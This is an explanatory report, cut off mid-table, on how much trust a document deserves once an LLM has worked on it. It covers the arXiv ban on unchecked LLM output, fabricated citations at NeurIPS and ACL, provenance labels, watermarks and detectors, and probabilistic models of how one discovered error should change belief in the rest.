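# How far trust in a whole document should fall after an unreliable generator has worked on it

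## The dispute, and the terms needed to settle it

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. They get numbers wrong, misreport what a source found, and cite works that don't exist. These invented citations are called fabricated references or hallucinated citations. Many reports, scientific papers, legal briefs and computer programs now mix text from LLMs with text from people, often with nothing to show which is which. A reader who learns this about a document, or finds one invented source in it, has to decide how much of the rest to believe. Courts have long faced the same problem with the remaining testimony of a witness who lied about one thing. In this report, *generator* means whatever produced a passage and has a record of making errors, usually an LLM.

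In May 2026 two researchers gave very different answers. One was Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who had led an audit of fabricated references in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports his view of what should happen to the papers the audit identified. When one or two fabricated references are incidental to the main findings, he said, a public correction may be more proportionate than retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper. He would retract a paper when the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and gave the example of one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

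A week later Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, announced a much harsher policy for arXiv, the online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Dietterich (2026), who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, wrote on the social network X that if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that its authors did not check what an LLM produced, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Those authors would lose the right to post on arXiv for a year.

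### What the arXiv rule covers

The rule is narrower than much of the reaction to it suggested. Researchers may still use LLMs for drafting, editing and analysis (The Next Web, 2026), and arXiv asks them to report any significant use. The penalty applies when a paper contains evidence that nobody read the output. Dietterich's examples were references to works that do not exist, a chatbot's offer to revise its summary left in the text, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers from the experiments.

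Dietterich did not spell out why such a trace should count against the whole paper, but the reasoning seems to go roughly like this. No referee has examined a preprint, so its readers depend on the authors having checked it. The trace proves that the authors left at least one passage unchecked. Nobody outside the team can tell which others they left unchecked, so readers can't trust any passage on the strength of the authors' names.

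A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers already posted. A moderator documents the evidence, and a section chair must confirm it. Authors can appeal, but they get no warning before a first ban, according to heise online. After the one-year ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before arXiv will post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described this condition more mildly to CERN Courier (2026), saying that arXiv imposes it in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three accepted papers. He also presented the measures as enforcement of existing standards, and arXiv's written policy did already make each author responsible for a paper's full contents, however produced. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that the penalties first appeared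 on X and not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also set them out in an interview with *Nature*.

Volume explains a good deal of the severity. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It now limits each author to two new papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at 42,000. ArXiv's moderators, who are volunteers, cannot check the data in 40,000 papers, but they can often find out fairly quickly that a cited paper does not exist.

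James Miller, an economist at Smith College, objected to the rule by asking whether every author must now verify every citation, including those in a language the author cannot read or on technical matters that only a co-author understands. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, collected that reply along with one from Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute. Ambrogioni argued that papers are long, that a copy-and-paste slip in the supplementary material can happen in otherwise good work, and that the peer-review condition turns a single slip into something like a lifetime ban. If arXiv does lift the condition after three papers, the complaint about a lifetime ban is much weaker.

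Co-authors are a harder problem. Vitomir Kovanovic of Adelaide University, writing in ScienceAlert (2026), thought joint responsibility reasonable for a team of two or three but harsh where dozens of specialists each contribute a part and trust the others to do theirs. He added that arXiv has no comparable ban for poor evidence or illogical argument. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that, for teams of thousands, arXiv would not suspend the full author list and would leave the main sanction to the collaboration. Joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed, but a paper with twenty willing authors, one of them careless, still seems to fall under the rule.

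Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, expects thousands of offending manuscripts a year. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he argued that arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer each appeal, and that if they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too small to deter anyone. One person replying on X predicted that well-connected authors would escape punishment. Dietterich agreed that both the detection algorithm and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study them.

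Nearly all of these objections are to the penalty. They do little to weaken the sentence about trust, and Kovanovic even allowed that it may be true as far as it goes.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

An earlier dispute was similar. In January 2026 the start-up GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, reported hallucinated citations in at least 53 of the more than 4,000 papers it had analysed from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. The NeurIPS board replied, as quoted in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". Its example was an author who gives an LLM a partial description of a real work and asks for a formatted reference. The LLM invents the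 missing details, but this does not change the quality of the paper's experiments.

Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, rejected the board's framing. Jessica argued that a conference should treat invented references as it would hallucinated experimental results, since authors cite earlier work to support their claims. Jessica knew that such references can appear innocently. Just before a deadline, a friend had given an LLM a complete and correct list of references to reformat, and found after submitting that it had added a nonexistent paper with the friend named as one of its authors. Jessica conceded that the proofs and experiments in such a paper may be sound, but said that this does not matter, because a conference should not signal tolerance for made-up evidence.

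The board and its critic are answering different questions, so they do not really contradict each other. The dispute involves at least three questions: whether a given claim is true, whether the document's conclusion stands, and whether the author deserves a sanction.

A claim's truth depends on the world, not on its author's habits. The sentence that a fabricated reference was supposed to support may still be correct and well documented elsewhere. A false sentence can also cite a real paper. Tay stresses that confirming a cited paper exists does not confirm that it supports the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate and biased citations of real works are the bigger problem and much harder to detect.

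Whether the conclusion stands depends on which claims support it. Topaz uses this test, and so does David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health, who holds that retraction depends on the role the citation plays in supporting the results. Under a similar rule, the publisher Taylor & Francis usually rejects a manuscript under review if the problem references are more than a small proportion of the total or substantially affect the integrity of the whole.

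Deciding on a sanction involves intent, recklessness and deterrence, which have no bearing on whether a sentence is true. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that research misconduct by definition includes intent, and that judging it is up to the author's institution. Resnik and Hosseini argued in a 2026 paper that hallucinated citations could count as misconduct in certain cases, while ordinary bibliographic errors are only poor scholarship. Deterrence can justify a strict rule even if most of the papers that break it are sound. After accepting more than 100 papers, the organisers of ACL (2026), a conference on computational linguistics, rejected them because the final versions cited nonexistent works. They treated these citations as a breach of the conference's publication ethics policy, whether a person or an LLM had written them. Despite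 its mild January statement, NeurIPS also treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

Much of the confusion comes from retraction, which people use to answer more than one of these questions. Topaz treats it as a verdict on the conclusion. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want every paper with a hallucinated reference retracted, partly because that might make authors check more carefully. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, says in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) that retraction corrects the literature and is not meant as a punishment. He also argues for retracting papers even when their major conclusions are unaffected, because he thinks the reader's trust can't be repaired.

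Sanders links conduct to truth by asking how anyone can trust authors to have scrutinised their data if they can't be bothered to check their references, which is easy. Dietterich's sentence rests on a similar inference, which treats the author's behaviour as evidence about claims that nobody has examined yet. This is legitimate, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often people who are careless with references are careless with everything else. The link is weak in the NeurIPS board's example and presumably strong in a paper that an LLM wrote from start to finish. Miller, who told Grove that a hallucinated reference is like driving 3 mph over the limit, evidently thinks the link is weak in general.

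### A report of 200 claims

Saying how much trust should fall requires a way to measure it. Suppose a person and an LLM each wrote part of a report that contains 200 claims. A *claim* is anything that someone could check on its own, such as a statement, a number, a reference or a line of code. Forty of the claims are *essential*, meaning that the report's conclusion would change if any one of them were false. The other 160 are background and detail.

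The *base rate* is the share of claims of a given kind that a generator gets wrong when nobody checks them. In a hypothetical example, if an LLM writes 1,000 unchecked statements and 50 are false, its base rate for statements is 5%. Its rates for other kinds of claim, such as references, may be quite different.

*Claim-level trust* is the probability that an unchecked claim picked at random is true. If the LLM wrote all 200 claims at a base rate of 5% and nobody checked any, about 10 are false and claim-level trust is 95%.

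*Whole-document trust* is the probability that every essential claim is true, and it can be far lower. If each of the 40 essential claims has a 95% chance of being true, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

So a reader could be wrong to rely on this report's conclusion even if almost any single sentence in it deserves belief. Whole-document trust would reach 90% only if the error rate among the essential claims fell to about one in 380.

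That calculation assumes that errors occur independently, and they may not. Suppose nine reports in ten contain no errors, while half the claims in the tenth are false. A claim picked at random from one of these reports still has a 95% chance of being true, but whole-document trust is about 90% instead of 13%. The average error rate alone does not determine how far a reader can rely on the conclusion.

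The remaining terms describe how trust changes. A *prior probability* is how likely something is before a particular piece of evidence, and a *posterior probability* is how likely it is afterwards. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 references from a generator are real, so the prior probability that any one of them is real is 95%. A reader looks one up in a database that lists 90% of real works and no fabricated ones, and doesn't find it. Of the 1,000 references, 95 real ones and all 50 fabricated ones would be missing from the database. The posterior probability that this reference is real is therefore 95 out of 145, or about 66%. The failed search is evidence against the reference, but much weaker evidence than the reader might think.

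In these terms, Dietterich's sentence is about posteriors, or what a reader should think of the other 199 claims once one has turned out to be invented. "Can't trust" could mean that each of them is now probably false. It could also mean that the authors' endorsement no longer adds any assurance, so each claim is only as reliable as the generator's unchecked output. With a base rate of 5%, the second reading leaves claim-level trust at 95%. If errors are independent, the chance that all 40 essential claims are true is then less than one in seven.

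## Finding out what the generator wrote and what depends on it

A reader who has no idea which of the 200 claims the LLM wrote has to treat all of them as its work. With the 5% base rate used earlier, whole-document trust is then only about 13%. Suppose instead that good records show the LLM wrote only 60 claims, eight of them essential, and that the person who wrote the rest gets 1% of claims wrong. If errors are independent, whole-document trust is

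0.95^8 × 0.99^32 ≈ 0.48

The reader has not checked any claims yet. If they checked the eight essential claims that came from the LLM and found them all true, the figure would rise to about 72%.

*Provenance* is a record of who or what produced each part of a document, and from what. Most documents have very little of it, and some kinds of record are much stronger evidence than others.

### Edit histories and labelled passages

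The best records are those made while the document was being written. Word processors such as Google Docs keep past versions of a file, so a reader with access can see when each passage appeared and which account added it. If the author also kept the conversation with the LLM, the reader can match a passage to the output it came from and see what the author changed afterwards.

An edit history starts only when text reaches the editor, though. Four hundred words that appear in one second almost certainly came from somewhere else, but an author who retypes an LLM's answer leaves much the same history as one who composes at the keyboard. The history also stays behind when the author exports a PDF, which is usually all that readers get. (Software projects keep comparable records for code, and courts ask for a chain of custody for physical evidence.)

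AI companies could log what their systems write, but outsiders can't count on them to do so. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary guide to EU law for AI companies and publishers, makes such logs optional. Under the code, users must have control over what a company logs and how long it keeps the data, and companies make no general commitment to record prompts.

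Labels on individual passages can survive publication, if the author applies them. In March 2026 LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, made them compulsory. Its moderators set out the rule in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. It counts all of the following as LLM output:

- text that an LLM wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially edited or revised
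- text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited or revised

The rule exempts code, and text that an LLM only lightly edited. It also exempts text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help, unless the person borrows the LLM's language. The moderators later explained that they meant borrowing whole phrases, not single terms.

Authors must put LLM output either in a block whose header names the model or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Software scores each post for signs of LLM text and automatically rejects those above a threshold, which the moderators have lowered. This check now applies to established users too. The previous policy was close to a ban in practice, but the moderators admitted that they had enforced it very inconsistently on those users.

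Several users objected that their work does not divide this way. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the audio and samples of earlier writing, and edits what comes back. Nanda thought the rule would put several popular posts entirely inside LLM blocks, and proposed a tag with several options for how much an LLM contributed. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the site, replied that dictation with light editing needs no block. Habryka put the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. Another user wrote that good "cyborg writing", in which a person and a model work on the same text, almost never separates into human blocks and AI blocks. The moderators agreed that the feature doesn't divide text neatly, but worried that a finer scheme would be harder for authors and readers to understand.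 For now, if an LLM drafts a summary and the author heavily edits it, the whole passage goes in a block labeled "LLM+Human", so a reader can't tell whether the author or the LLM supplied a given number.

Readers can also miss a label. LessWrong's blocks use a slightly different font, and some readers thought only the first paragraph of a long block came from the model. One follows the site through a feed reader, which drops the formatting.

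For judging truth, the exemption for LLM-assisted research matters most. If an author writes every word, the rule requires no label, even if an LLM helped with the research. The moderators wanted to protect posts as testimony, so that a reader who asks why an author is confident of something can expect a real answer. This concerns whose beliefs a sentence expresses. One commenter cared far more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than about whether it had written the words, and suggested flagging facts that nobody had independently verified. Another pointed to a post on solar storms, researched with an LLM's help, that the moderators had chosen to feature. One moderator defended the post, but after learning that an expert had judged its plasma physics mostly wrong, tentatively conceded that it had more errors than was acceptable, while still thinking the core thesis was fine.

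### Marks and disclosures under EU law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's Q&A page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that accepted its section on marking.

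The marking duty generally covers text that is partly AI-generated. The European Commission's press release on its guidelines counts such text as synthetic content, but exempts standard editing such as correcting spelling and grammar. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, summarises the exemption as covering systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. So the provider must mark a paragraph that an LLM has rewritten, but not one in which it has only fixed the commas. The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July, but they will not formally apply until every language version is ready (European Commission, 2026).

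Publishers have a separate duty to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The code provides one icon for fully generated content and another for modified content, and it allows publishers to label only the AI-written part of a text.

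Suppose the 200-claim report concerns a public question. If its publisher has a review process and names a person with editorial responsibility, the report needs no label, even if an LLM wrote most of it. Under the code, the publisher must describe its review process in general but need not document the review of each text. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the report. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the labels are meant to inform people about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness, so a label is not a warning about accuracy either.

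For text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document, the code requires providers to add signed metadata as well as a watermark. Under the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), software writes a statement about the file's origin into its metadata and signs the statement cryptographically. Anyone can then verify who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

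A credential in a file's metadata is strong evidence about the file as a whole, but it usually can't show which paragraphs the generator wrote. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a credential that records only that Claude made or processed the file, and gives only image formats as examples. The code encourages providers to add the name of the system, the time and the type of operation. It also recommends combining several operations into one marker, which keeps the metadata simple but removes detail that a reader would need to trace a claim.

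Signed metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes and screenshots among the causes. Copying a paragraph into another document also removes the metadata, and plain text in a chat window cannot carry any.

**Author disclosure.** The author usually knows more about how a document was written than any file can record. But a disclosure such as "we used an LLM for editing" could mean that the LLM corrected a comma or rewrote an argument. Authors can also be wrong about their own work. Nanda suggested letting people declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. Habryka answered that people, including many of the site's most highly rated users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true.

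### Watermarks and detectors

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing among plausible next words, normally at random. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices fit it better than they would by chance. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

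The watermark depends on free choices between words, so it is sparse where the wording has to be exact. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly come next. Names, dates and numbers, which a fact-checker most wants to trace, will often carry little of the watermark. The code also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), which *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) equates with roughly 150 words. A single claim in the report is usually one sentence, so a watermark can rarely show who wrote it.

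Even a clear watermark result is evidence about a document's wording, not its claims. If Claude translates a person's report, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, though every claim came from the person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team that uses Claude only to clean up its own press release could end up with an AI signature on it. An author who completely rewrites Claude's argument removes the watermark but keeps any false claims. Anthropic accepts that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

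Most readers can't run the test anyway. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers detection only as a private preview, for some companies and for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The code permits such limits because watermarks in plain text are less reliable. Each company has its own key, so a search for Claude's watermark can't identify text from another company's model. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. OpenAI dropped earlier plans for a text watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one, but in October 2026 it extended its marking work to text in the EU.

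Anthropic's explanation gives no error rates. The code requires providers to measure accuracy on texts of different lengths and kinds and to show that error rates are low, but it sets no numerical limit.

AI-text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero need no key, because they look for habits of style. The best ones do well on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram's rates of false alarms and misses were both close to zero on medium and long passages. Mixed text is harder to classify. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested detectors on human writing that LLMs had polished to different degrees, and found that they often flagged text as AI-generated after only minimal changes.

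Thai and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called EditLens to estimate how much an LLM had edited a text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, was 94.7% when it sorted texts into two classes. With a third class for mixed writing, the score fell to 90.4%. The team included Pangram staff, and newer models may write differently. Even if a detector correctly classifies the report as mixed, the reader still has to work out which 60 claims came from the LLM.

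LessWrong accidentally tested its own detector on four posts that Nanda had linked and said were written with substantial LLM assistance. All four scored zero. The final wording may have been mostly Nanda's, as the scores implied, but concluding that no LLM had shaped the posts would have been a mistake.

### How distrust spreads through an argument

Even if the reader learns which passages came from the LLM, a person may have calculated a total elsewhere from a figure the LLM supplied, and that total is no more reliable than the figure. Computer scientists use the term *taint* for a mark of distrust that passes from untrusted material to anything derived from it, and they have worked out several rules for how it should spread.

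Kenneth Biba proposed an early set in 1977, for computer systems that must keep reliable data free of contamination. Every file has an integrity level, and so does every person or program that uses files. Under Biba's strict rule, users may not read anything below their own level or write to anything above it. His *low-water-mark* rule is more permissive. Users may read anything, but one at level *u* who reads a file at level *f* drops to

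min(*u*, *f*)

and can then write only at that level or below. If an analyst reads an unchecked LLM summary on Tuesday, everything the analyst writes from then on counts as unchecked, while Monday's work keeps its level. Nobody needs to find out whether the analyst actually used the summary, and this makes the rule safe. It also makes the rule hard to live with, because levels can only fall. An office that uses LLMs every day would soon have nothing left above the bottom level.

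Such a system needs to let an authorized person check low-integrity data and raise its level, which security researchers call *endorsement*. David Clark and David Wilson included a similar step in their 1987 model of commercial security, in which an approved procedure must either convert outside data into trusted data or reject it. For a claim in a report, endorsement has to mean checking the claim against something other than the generator's own output, so an author who only rereads the LLM's paragraph and finds it plausible has not endorsed it.

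Whereas Biba's rule tracks who has read what, Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* of 1979 stores each belief with its justifications. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program finds every belief that relied on it and checks whether each still has another valid justification. It marks those with none left as "out", which means that they are no longer supported, not that they are false. Doyle also ruled out circular support, so two claims that rest only on each other both go out. This is useful for reports, where a summary can repeat a figure from the body and a later passage can then cite the summary as confirmation.

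Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen gave this kind of tracing a general algebra in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They were studying databases, but the method carries over to arguments. Give each input a symbol. If a result needs two inputs together, multiply their symbols, and if it can be derived in two alternative ways, add them. A claim that follows from *a* and *b* together, or from *c* alone, has the provenance

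*ab* + *c*

Setting *a* to zero withdraws it and reduces the expression to *c*, so the claim can still be derived. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, though subtraction and division may be impossible. Evaluating the same expression in different semirings gives different information about the claim. With whole numbers, the result is the number of ways to derive the claim. With integrity levels, multiplication can mean taking the lower level and addition taking the higher. The claim then gets the level of the weakest input in its best derivation, which is Biba's minimum with an allowance for independent support.

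### Ten claims about streetlights

Here is a small hypothetical argument for replacing a town's streetlights. An LLM wrote claim 3 and cited a study that does not exist. A person took the other basic claims directly from the sources in the table.

| Claim | Support | If claim 3 goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The old lamps use 1.6 million kWh a year | Meter readings | Stays |
| 2. Electricity costs the town $0.20 per kWh | Supply contract | Stays |
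| 3. New lamps would use 60% less electricity | LLM, with a fabricated reference | Goes |
| 4. The town would save $192,000 a year | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | Goes |
| 5. The new lamps would cost $900,000 | Supplier's quote | Stays |
| 6. The project would pay for itself within five years | Claims 4 and 5 | Goes |
| 7. The cables safely carry the present load | Inspection | Stays |
| 8. The cables would safely carry the new load | Claims 3 and 7 together, or a load test on one street | Stays |
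| 9. A third of the old lamps are past their design life | Maintenance log | Stays |
| 10. The manufacturer has stopped making the old lamps | Manufacturer's letter | Stays |

Claim 3 supports the claims about the saving, the payback period and the safety of the cables. The load test separately supports the safety claim. If *x* with a number stands for each basic claim and *t* stands for the load test, the provenance of claim 6 is *x*1·*x*2·*x*3·*x*5, which becomes zero without claim 3. The provenance of claim 8 is *x*3·*x*7 + *t*, which becomes *t* without claim 3.

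A reader who thinks claim 3 is only doubtful can use probabilities instead. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being true, while the other basic claims and the load test are each 99% reliable and independent. The chance that everything behind claim 6 holds is 0.5 × 0.99^3, or about 49%. For claim 8, the reader needs the chance that at least one line of support holds. Simply adding the two probabilities would count the cases where both hold twice, so the calculation is

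1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.995

The fabricated reference has hardly affected the claim about the cables.

A whole-document rule, like the one Dietterich announced for arXiv, would discard all ten claims, and someone would have to verify all seven basic claims to restore the argument. The dependency rule discards three claims and requires checking only how much electricity the new lamps use. If the true figure is close to 60%, that claim can be restored, along with claims 4 and 6.

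The dependency rule is not especially lenient, however. It keeps seven of the ten claims but removes the payback period, which is probably the main reason to replace the lamps. An editor who deleted only claim 3 and its reference would leave nine sentences, including an unsupported conclusion.

The example depends heavily on a person having taken the other figures from their sources. Suppose the LLM copied the meter readings, the quote and everything else into the report. Then the load test and each basic claim have an extra factor, *g*, for how reliably the LLM copies. Setting *g* to zero removes all ten claims, so the dependency rule gives the same result as the whole-document rule. Dietterich's argument makes sense in these terms if the common factor is the authors' checking, since one fabricated reference shows that this checking failed at least once. But a generator that gets one figure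 wrong may copy the next one correctly, so zero is too harsh a value for *g*. The reader can also avoid the problem for any single claim by going to the source. Endorsing claim 1 by comparing it with the meter readings gives it support that doesn't depend on *g*.

### What leaves no mark

All of these methods start from a passage or claim that someone can mark as suspect, so they can miss cases where a generator misleads by leaving something out. Suppose the new lamps don't fit the town's existing poles, and adapting the poles would cost $600,000. The LLM had the engineer's memo about this but didn't mention the problem. Claims 1 to 5 may all be accurate and have perfect edit histories, but the project would still take nearly eight years to pay for itself. The mistake is in claim 6, even though a person may have calculated it correctly from the figures in the report.

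Framing causes similar trouble. An LLM that compares new lamps only with the old ones, and not with dimming the old ones after midnight, can make buying new lamps look better without writing anything false. If a person then writes up that comparison in their own words, LessWrong's rule doesn't require a block, and a watermark or detector is unlikely to find anything.

A provenance expression lists the inputs that went into a result, so it does not include the engineer's memo. *Why Not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) describes how to find out why an item that a user expected is missing from a database query's results. But the user has to know which item to ask about, and the streetlight report's reader has never heard of the memo.

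Biba's low-water-mark rule accounts for omissions, though crudely. Because the author read the evidence the LLM selected, the rule lowers everything the author wrote afterwards to the LLM's integrity level. It is reasonable to suspect the whole argument in this situation, even if every sentence is correct.

A more targeted remedy is to add the missing assumption, that the report leaves out no large cost, as an eleventh claim. Claim 6 depends on this assumption, which is supported only by the LLM's choice of what to include. Checking it means looking for costs without starting from the LLM's list, perhaps by asking the town's engineer what else the project would require.

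## How far one discovered error should lower trust in the rest

Suppose a reader checks one of the report's 200 claims at random and finds that it is false. This doesn't change whether the other 199 are true, but the reader has learned something about how the author worked.

### Did anyone check?

In the simplest model, either the author checked the report and 1% of its claims are false, or nobody checked it and 15% are false. Before looking anything up, the reader puts the chance that the author checked it at 70%. These numbers are hypothetical, and 15% is a higher base rate than the 5% in the earlier examples.

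Imagine 1,000 reports of this sort, 700 checked and 300 unchecked, and a reader who draws one claim at random from each. The draws from the checked reports will include about 7 false claims, and those from the unchecked reports about 45. Of the 52 reports in which the reader hits a false claim, 45 are therefore unchecked:

45 / 52 ≈ 0.87

So a single false claim raises the probability that nobody checked from 30% to about 87%. To get the expected error rate among the remaining claims, the reader averages the two rates using the new probabilities as weights:

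0.865 × 15% + 0.135 × 1% ≈ 13.1%

Before the discovery, the same calculation with weights of 30% and 70% gave 5.2%. Claim-level trust has fallen from about 95% to 87%.

Whole-document trust falls much further. All 40 essential claims are true in about 67% of checked reports (0.99^40), but in only about 0.15% of unchecked ones (0.85^40). Before the discovery, the chance that all 40 were true was

0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.47

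and afterwards it is

0.135 × 0.67 + 0.865 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.09

This assumes the false claim was one of the 160 background claims. If it was essential, the conclusion has already failed and someone has to repair it. The starting figure of 47% is much higher than the 13% calculated earlier for nearly the same average error rate, because here most of the errors are in reports that nobody checked.

These numbers partly support both sides of the dispute over invented references. The NeurIPS board was right that such an error does not necessarily invalidate a paper's contents. About 87% of the remaining claims should still be true, and a second false claim drawn at random would raise the expected error rate only to 14.9%. In this model the rate can never exceed 15%, which is the rate when nobody has checked the paper. But Dietterich was right that readers can no longer rely on the paper as a whole,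 because the chance that all its essential claims are true has dropped from nearly even to about one in eleven. "We can't trust anything" is too strong only if it means that each claim is now probably false.

The 15% ceiling holds only if nothing worse than an unchecked report is possible. Suppose the reader allows a 1% chance that the author made most of the report up, so that 80% of its claims are false, and lowers the chance of an ordinary unchecked report to 29%. Finding one false claim then raises the expected error rate among the rest from about 6% to 22%. This remote possibility has a large effect because the first claim checked is much more likely to be false in a mostly invented report.

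In Topaz's example of a paper that should be retracted, reported by Retraction Watch, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. If each reference had an independent 15% chance of being false, the chance of finding 18 or more would be less than one in ten million. A reader should therefore give up the 15% figure, at least for that paper's references, as well as conclude that nobody checked them.

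### How the error came to light

The calculation also assumes that the reader drew the claim at random, and critics rarely work this way. Suppose a critic who dislikes the report's conclusion goes through all 200 claims and announces only that at least one is false. An unchecked report would almost certainly have a false claim somewhere. But a checked report would have two on average, and the chance that it has at least one is

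1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

A search of a careful author's report is nearly as likely to lead to the announcement as a search of a careless author's, so the announcement raises the probability that nobody checked from 30% to only about 33%. The expected error rate among the other claims stays near 5%.

Philosophers know a version of this situation as the preface paradox. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but, having received corrections to earlier books, also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Makinson's real-life example was the mathematician R. L. Wilder, whose preface thanked colleagues and took the blame for the errors "to be found herein". Each of the author's beliefs seems rational, yet they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively concluded that a set of beliefs can be irrational even if each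 belief in it is rational, which would mean that the author ought to change some of them.

Not everyone accepts that the author is inconsistent. Jacquette (*Logic of the preface paradox*, 2008) offered a simple way to avoid the inconsistency, while Shaffer (*Safety and the Preface Paradox*, 2018) tried to resolve the paradox with a condition on what counts as knowledge. Shaffer traced the problem to the errors people typically make, despite their best efforts, when they verify large sets of sentences. For a reader who thinks in probabilities, the contradiction largely disappears, because a careful author can be 99% sure of each of 200 claims and only 13% sure that all of them are true. That author already expects a persistent critic to find an error, so readers shouldn't be surprised when one does.

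The announcement would be far more useful if the critic also said how many claims they examined and how many were false. The table gives the probability that nobody checked the report, starting from 30%. It assumes that the critic chose the claims at random and recognised every false one.

| Claims examined | Critic reports "at least one false" | Critic reports "exactly one false" |
|---|---|---|
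| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 78% |
| 10 | 78% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 26% |
| 50 | 52% | Under 1% |
| 200 | 33% | Practically zero |

A reader who checks 20 claims and finds exactly one false should be slightly less suspicious than before, since an unchecked report would have had about three false claims in 20. Someone who posts a screenshot of one bad claim has usually left out how many claims they checked and how many were false. A reader who skims a page and looks up whichever claim seems oddest is somewhere between these two cases, because they have in effect examined several claims and reported the worst.

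Topaz's audit was exhaustive. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that it covered 2.5 million papers and 126 million references, or about 50 per paper. A single hit in a paper matters a lot because the audit was looking for fake references, which careful authors very rarely produce. If the audit had counted every sort of mistake, one hit would mean little.

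### Invented sources, typing slips and leftover remarks

Kinds of error are easier to compare if the update is written in odds. The reader starts with odds of 3 to 7 that nobody checked, then multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio* to get the new odds. This ratio is how many times more probable the discovery is if nobody checked than if the author did. For a random false claim, the ratio was 15% divided by 1%, or 15, so the odds became 45 to 7.

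The ratio depends on the kind of error discovered. In the table below, the second and third columns are guesses at how often a reader would find each kind in checked and unchecked reports, and the remaining figures are calculated from the two-state model.

| Discovery | In checked reports | In unchecked reports | Chance that nobody checked | Error rate in the rest | Whole-document trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
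| Typing slip | 60% | 80% | 36% | 6.1% | 43% |
| Invented source | 2% | 40% | 90% | 13.5% | 7% |
| Leftover chatbot remark | 0.1% | 10% | 98% | 14.7% | 2% |

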